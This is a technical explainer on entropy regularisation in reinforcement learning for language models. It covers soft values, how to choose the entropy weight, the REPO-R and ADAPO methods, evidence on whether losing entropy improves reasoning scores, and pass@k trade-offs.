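The policy converges exponentially fast to one proportional to exp(Q/τ), which in the three-action example earns 0.971 at τ = 0.1. A smaller τ reduces the bias from regularisation but weakens the convergence guarantee. The proof shows that the error in the logits shrinks at each step by at least a fraction τη × (the smallest action probability), where η is the step size. Near the optimum, with the largest step size the theorem allows, this is about 0.5% per step at τ = 0.1 and about 2 × 10⁻²⁰% at τ = 0.01.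 Reward may improve much faster than this, because the part of the error that shrinks most slowly can belong to a poor action that the agent rarely takes.

Mei and colleagues suggest using the entropy term until the best action is the most likely, then switching it off. The second stage converges at order 1/t, without the long delay that a bad starting policy can cause. But their bound on the length of the first stage grows with e^(1/τ), and the agent has to know when to switch. They also consider lowering τ gradually, in proportion to Δ/log t. An agent does not normally know Δ, though, and they prove only partial results for this schedule.

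An entropy term is a crude way to explore, because it rewards randomness whether or not the agent is uncertain. At τ = 0.1, an agent that knows action 3 is worth exactly 0.5 will still take it about once in 200 attempts.

### Counting entropy in the update or in the value

An entropy term can enter training in two ways. PPO's optional bonus, as Ghosh and colleagues derive it, adds entropy in the current state to the update and leaves the action values alone. The theorems by Mei and colleagues also count future entropy as part of the reward, which gives "soft" values:

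Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ V_soft(next state)

V_soft(s) = average of Q_soft(s,a) under the policy + τH(π) in state s

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. Door A leads to one way of earning a reward of 1, and door B leads to three. If the entropy bonus is only in the update, the agent chooses each door half the time. With soft values and no discounting, door B is worth 1 + τ ln 3, so the agent chooses it 75% of the time for any τ > 0, and all four routes are equally likely.

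Soft values can also make an agent prefer a worse outcome because it leaves more options. If the reward behind door B falls to 0.95, then at τ = 0.1 the agent chooses B 65% of the time with soft values and 38% of the time with the simple bonus.

The choice between a simple entropy bonus and counting entropy in the returns may matter less in practice than in this example. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) compared the two on Atari games, using the policy gradient algorithm A2C with τ = 0.01. Counting entropy in the returns did as well as the simple bonus, and possibly better, even though the settings had been tuned for the simple bonus.

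### Choosing the weight

A suitable τ depends on the size of the rewards and the number of actions. At τ = 0.1, the poor third action in the three-action example has a probability of only 0.5%. If a language model has one good next token worth 1 and 149,999 useless ones worth 0, the same τ makes the good token about 22,000 times as likely as any other single token, but the useless tokens together still have 87% of the probability. Lowering τ to 0.05 reduces their share to 0.03%.

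This sensitivity may be why a fixed bonus is hard to use with language models. Jin and colleagues note that a large weight makes entropy rise rapidly and a small one has no effect, so they used an adaptive rule from earlier work. The rule applies the bonus only while entropy is below a chosen threshold. It raises the bonus's weight by a fixed amount at each step below the threshold and lowers it by the same amount at each step above.

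Petrenko and colleagues add that an exact bonus takes a lot of memory, because it needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Their alternative, Regulated Entropy Policy Optimization (REPO), changes the advantage instead:

A_REPO(a) = A(a) − c [ln π(a) − average of ln π]

Averaged over the policy's own actions, this gives exactly the gradient of an entropy bonus with weight c, but it can be estimated from the sampled tokens alone. In the three-action example, when the policy's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), setting c = 0.1 changes the advantages from (0.07, −0.03, −0.43) to about (0.03, 0.05, −0.28). The second-best action now has the highest advantage because the policy takes it less often than is optimal with the bonus.

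The version they tested, REPO-R, makes the correction proportional to the size of the advantage and uses ln π without subtracting its average. It multiplies a positive advantage by 1 − ζ ln π(a) and a negative one by 1 + ζ ln π(a), where ζ sets the strength. At ζ = 0.05, a token with a probability of 1% is reinforced 23% more if its advantage is positive and penalised 23% less if its advantage is negative. A controller doubles ζ when entropy is below its initial level and halves it when entropy is above. If ζ becomes very small, its sign can flip, and REPO-R then lowers entropy. Their other method, ADAPO, adjusts PPO's upper clipping limit to keep entropy near the same target.

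### Do language models trade entropy for performance?

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* suggests that a loss of entropy is the price of better performance. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation

R = −a e^H + b

where R is the score on test problems and a and b are fitted constants. As entropy falls, the score rises, until it reaches a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. In the first 200 training steps, when the models lost 73% of their entropy, they also made 76% of their eventual gain.

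The formula fits those figures well. If entropy starts at 0.3, a 73% fall produces 76% of the possible gain. But at such low entropies the exponential is almost a straight line, so many other curves would fit too. Cui and colleagues also derived the formula from runs where nothing kept entropy from falling. Scores rise and entropy falls during training, so the two would be correlated even if losing entropy did nothing to improve scores.

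Jin and colleagues tested this by holding entropy up. They measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy on 1,000 prompts before training and used that value as the threshold for the adaptive bonus. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the threshold. The model trained without the bonus improved quickly on the 2024 AIME and then levelled off, while the model trained with it kept improving and overtook the other. The law therefore does not hold when developers intervene to keep entropy up.

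Results from Cui and colleagues' own two remedies support the same conclusion. Both methods limit updates on the tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage. According to the *Recipe* for these methods in verl, a software library for training language models, the average score of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 45.8 with GRPO to 52.2 with the better of the two. On the 2024 AIME, its score rose from 21.8 to 36.8.

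There is also evidence that losing entropy can help. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) trains a model without using any correct answers, with its negative average token entropy as the only reward. Petrenko and colleagues attribute such results to the starting model, which often gives right answers more probability than wrong ones. Sharpening such a model makes a single answer from it more reliable.

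### Entropy over the whole of training

Petrenko and colleagues argue that a model's entropy throughout training matters more than its final value. They added up the entropy at every step up to a checkpoint and found that this total was positively correlated with test accuracy. Part of the correlation arises because the total can only grow during training and accuracy usually grows too. Comparing algorithms is more informative, so the table gives each algorithm's average score for Qwen-3-32B and the change in entropy between the start of training and the best checkpoint.

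| Algorithm | AppWorld score | Change in entropy | AIME 2024 score | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77% | −36% | 53% | +28% |
| GRPO | 67% | −57% | 51% | +40% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 71% | +27% | not tested | not tested |
| REPO-R | 73% | +7% | 49% | +117% |
| ADAPO | 78% | +102% | 46% | +198% |
| DAPO | 73% | +298% | 43% | +519% |

On AppWorld, all three methods that add entropy control to GRPO or DAPO matched or beat the algorithm they modify. But RLOO lost more than a third of its entropy and scored almost as well as ADAPO. On the AIME, the order is reversed, and scores fall with each increase in entropy. The AIME has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little, but DAPO scored ten points below RLOO, which is harder to dismiss.

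Petrenko and colleagues suggest that the Qwen-3 models had already been heavily optimised for the AIME, while AppWorld required new skills. Their results with an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, fit this explanation, since a model that can already do much of a task loses less when it stops exploring. Qwen2.5-32B solved nearly 40% of AppWorld tasks before training, compared with under 10% for the Qwen-3 models. RLOO's entropy collapsed quickly with this model and LOOP's did not, but RLOO still scored 72% to LOOP's 75%.

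The harm from entropy collapse is clearer when a model has to learn a second task. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on either mathematics or AppWorld, then continued training the best checkpoint on the other task. Models trained with GRPO did poorly in the second stage, whichever task came first. Those trained with DAPO or REPO-R started the second stage with plenty of entropy and kept improving. Learning can stall in practice because a policy that is good enough for one task may produce too little variety to learn the next.

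Low entropy can also make a model's confidence less useful. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO training raised the probabilities of both correct and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them. A negative entropy bonus made this worse, and a positive one reduced it.

### One attempt or many

Whether lost variety is a failure also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In Park and colleagues' 15 runs with different clipping limits, entropy tracked pass@32 but not average accuracy. This may be because pass@32 requires only one correct answer in 32 attempts, so more varied attempts can raise it even when average accuracy stays the same.

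If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The single-attempt score is linear in p, like expected reward, while pass@k flattens as p rises. Suppose one method solves 60% of problems and another solves the remaining 40%, and the model cannot predict which method a problem needs.

| How often the model uses the second method | One attempt | At least one success in 32 |
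|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 60% |
| 10% of the time | 58% | 98.6% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | almost 100% |

The deterministic policy is best for a single attempt. Using the weaker method a tenth of the time lowers single-attempt accuracy by 2 points but raises the chance of finding an answer in 32 attempts by nearly 39 points. Using it more often adds almost nothing to that chance. Randomness that only produces more mistakes would lower single-attempt accuracy without solving any new problems.

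Jin and colleagues found less clear-cut correlations. They trained only on mathematics and used 64 attempts to calculate the rank correlation between entropy and each score.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy | At least one success in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
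| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Park and colleagues found that entropy is more closely tied to success given many attempts than to average accuracy on four of the five mathematics benchmarks, all except the 2024 AIME. The two benchmarks outside mathematics do not follow this pattern. The strong negative association for programming may partly reflect change over time, if programming skill improved while entropy fell.

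Many attempts are most useful when a check, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can identify the right one. Without such a check, a user who asks once gets one answer, so the single-attempt score is the relevant one. In creative work, variety is part of what the user wants, and a reward such as MARA's can encourage it directly.

Petrenko and colleagues note that some researchers now train models on the many-attempt score itself. Its gradient is

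k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

With k = 32, a problem the model solves 10% of the time has a weight of 1.2, and one it solves half the time has a weight of about 0.00000001. Training on this objective therefore does almost nothing to further sharpen the model's answers to problems it can already solve.
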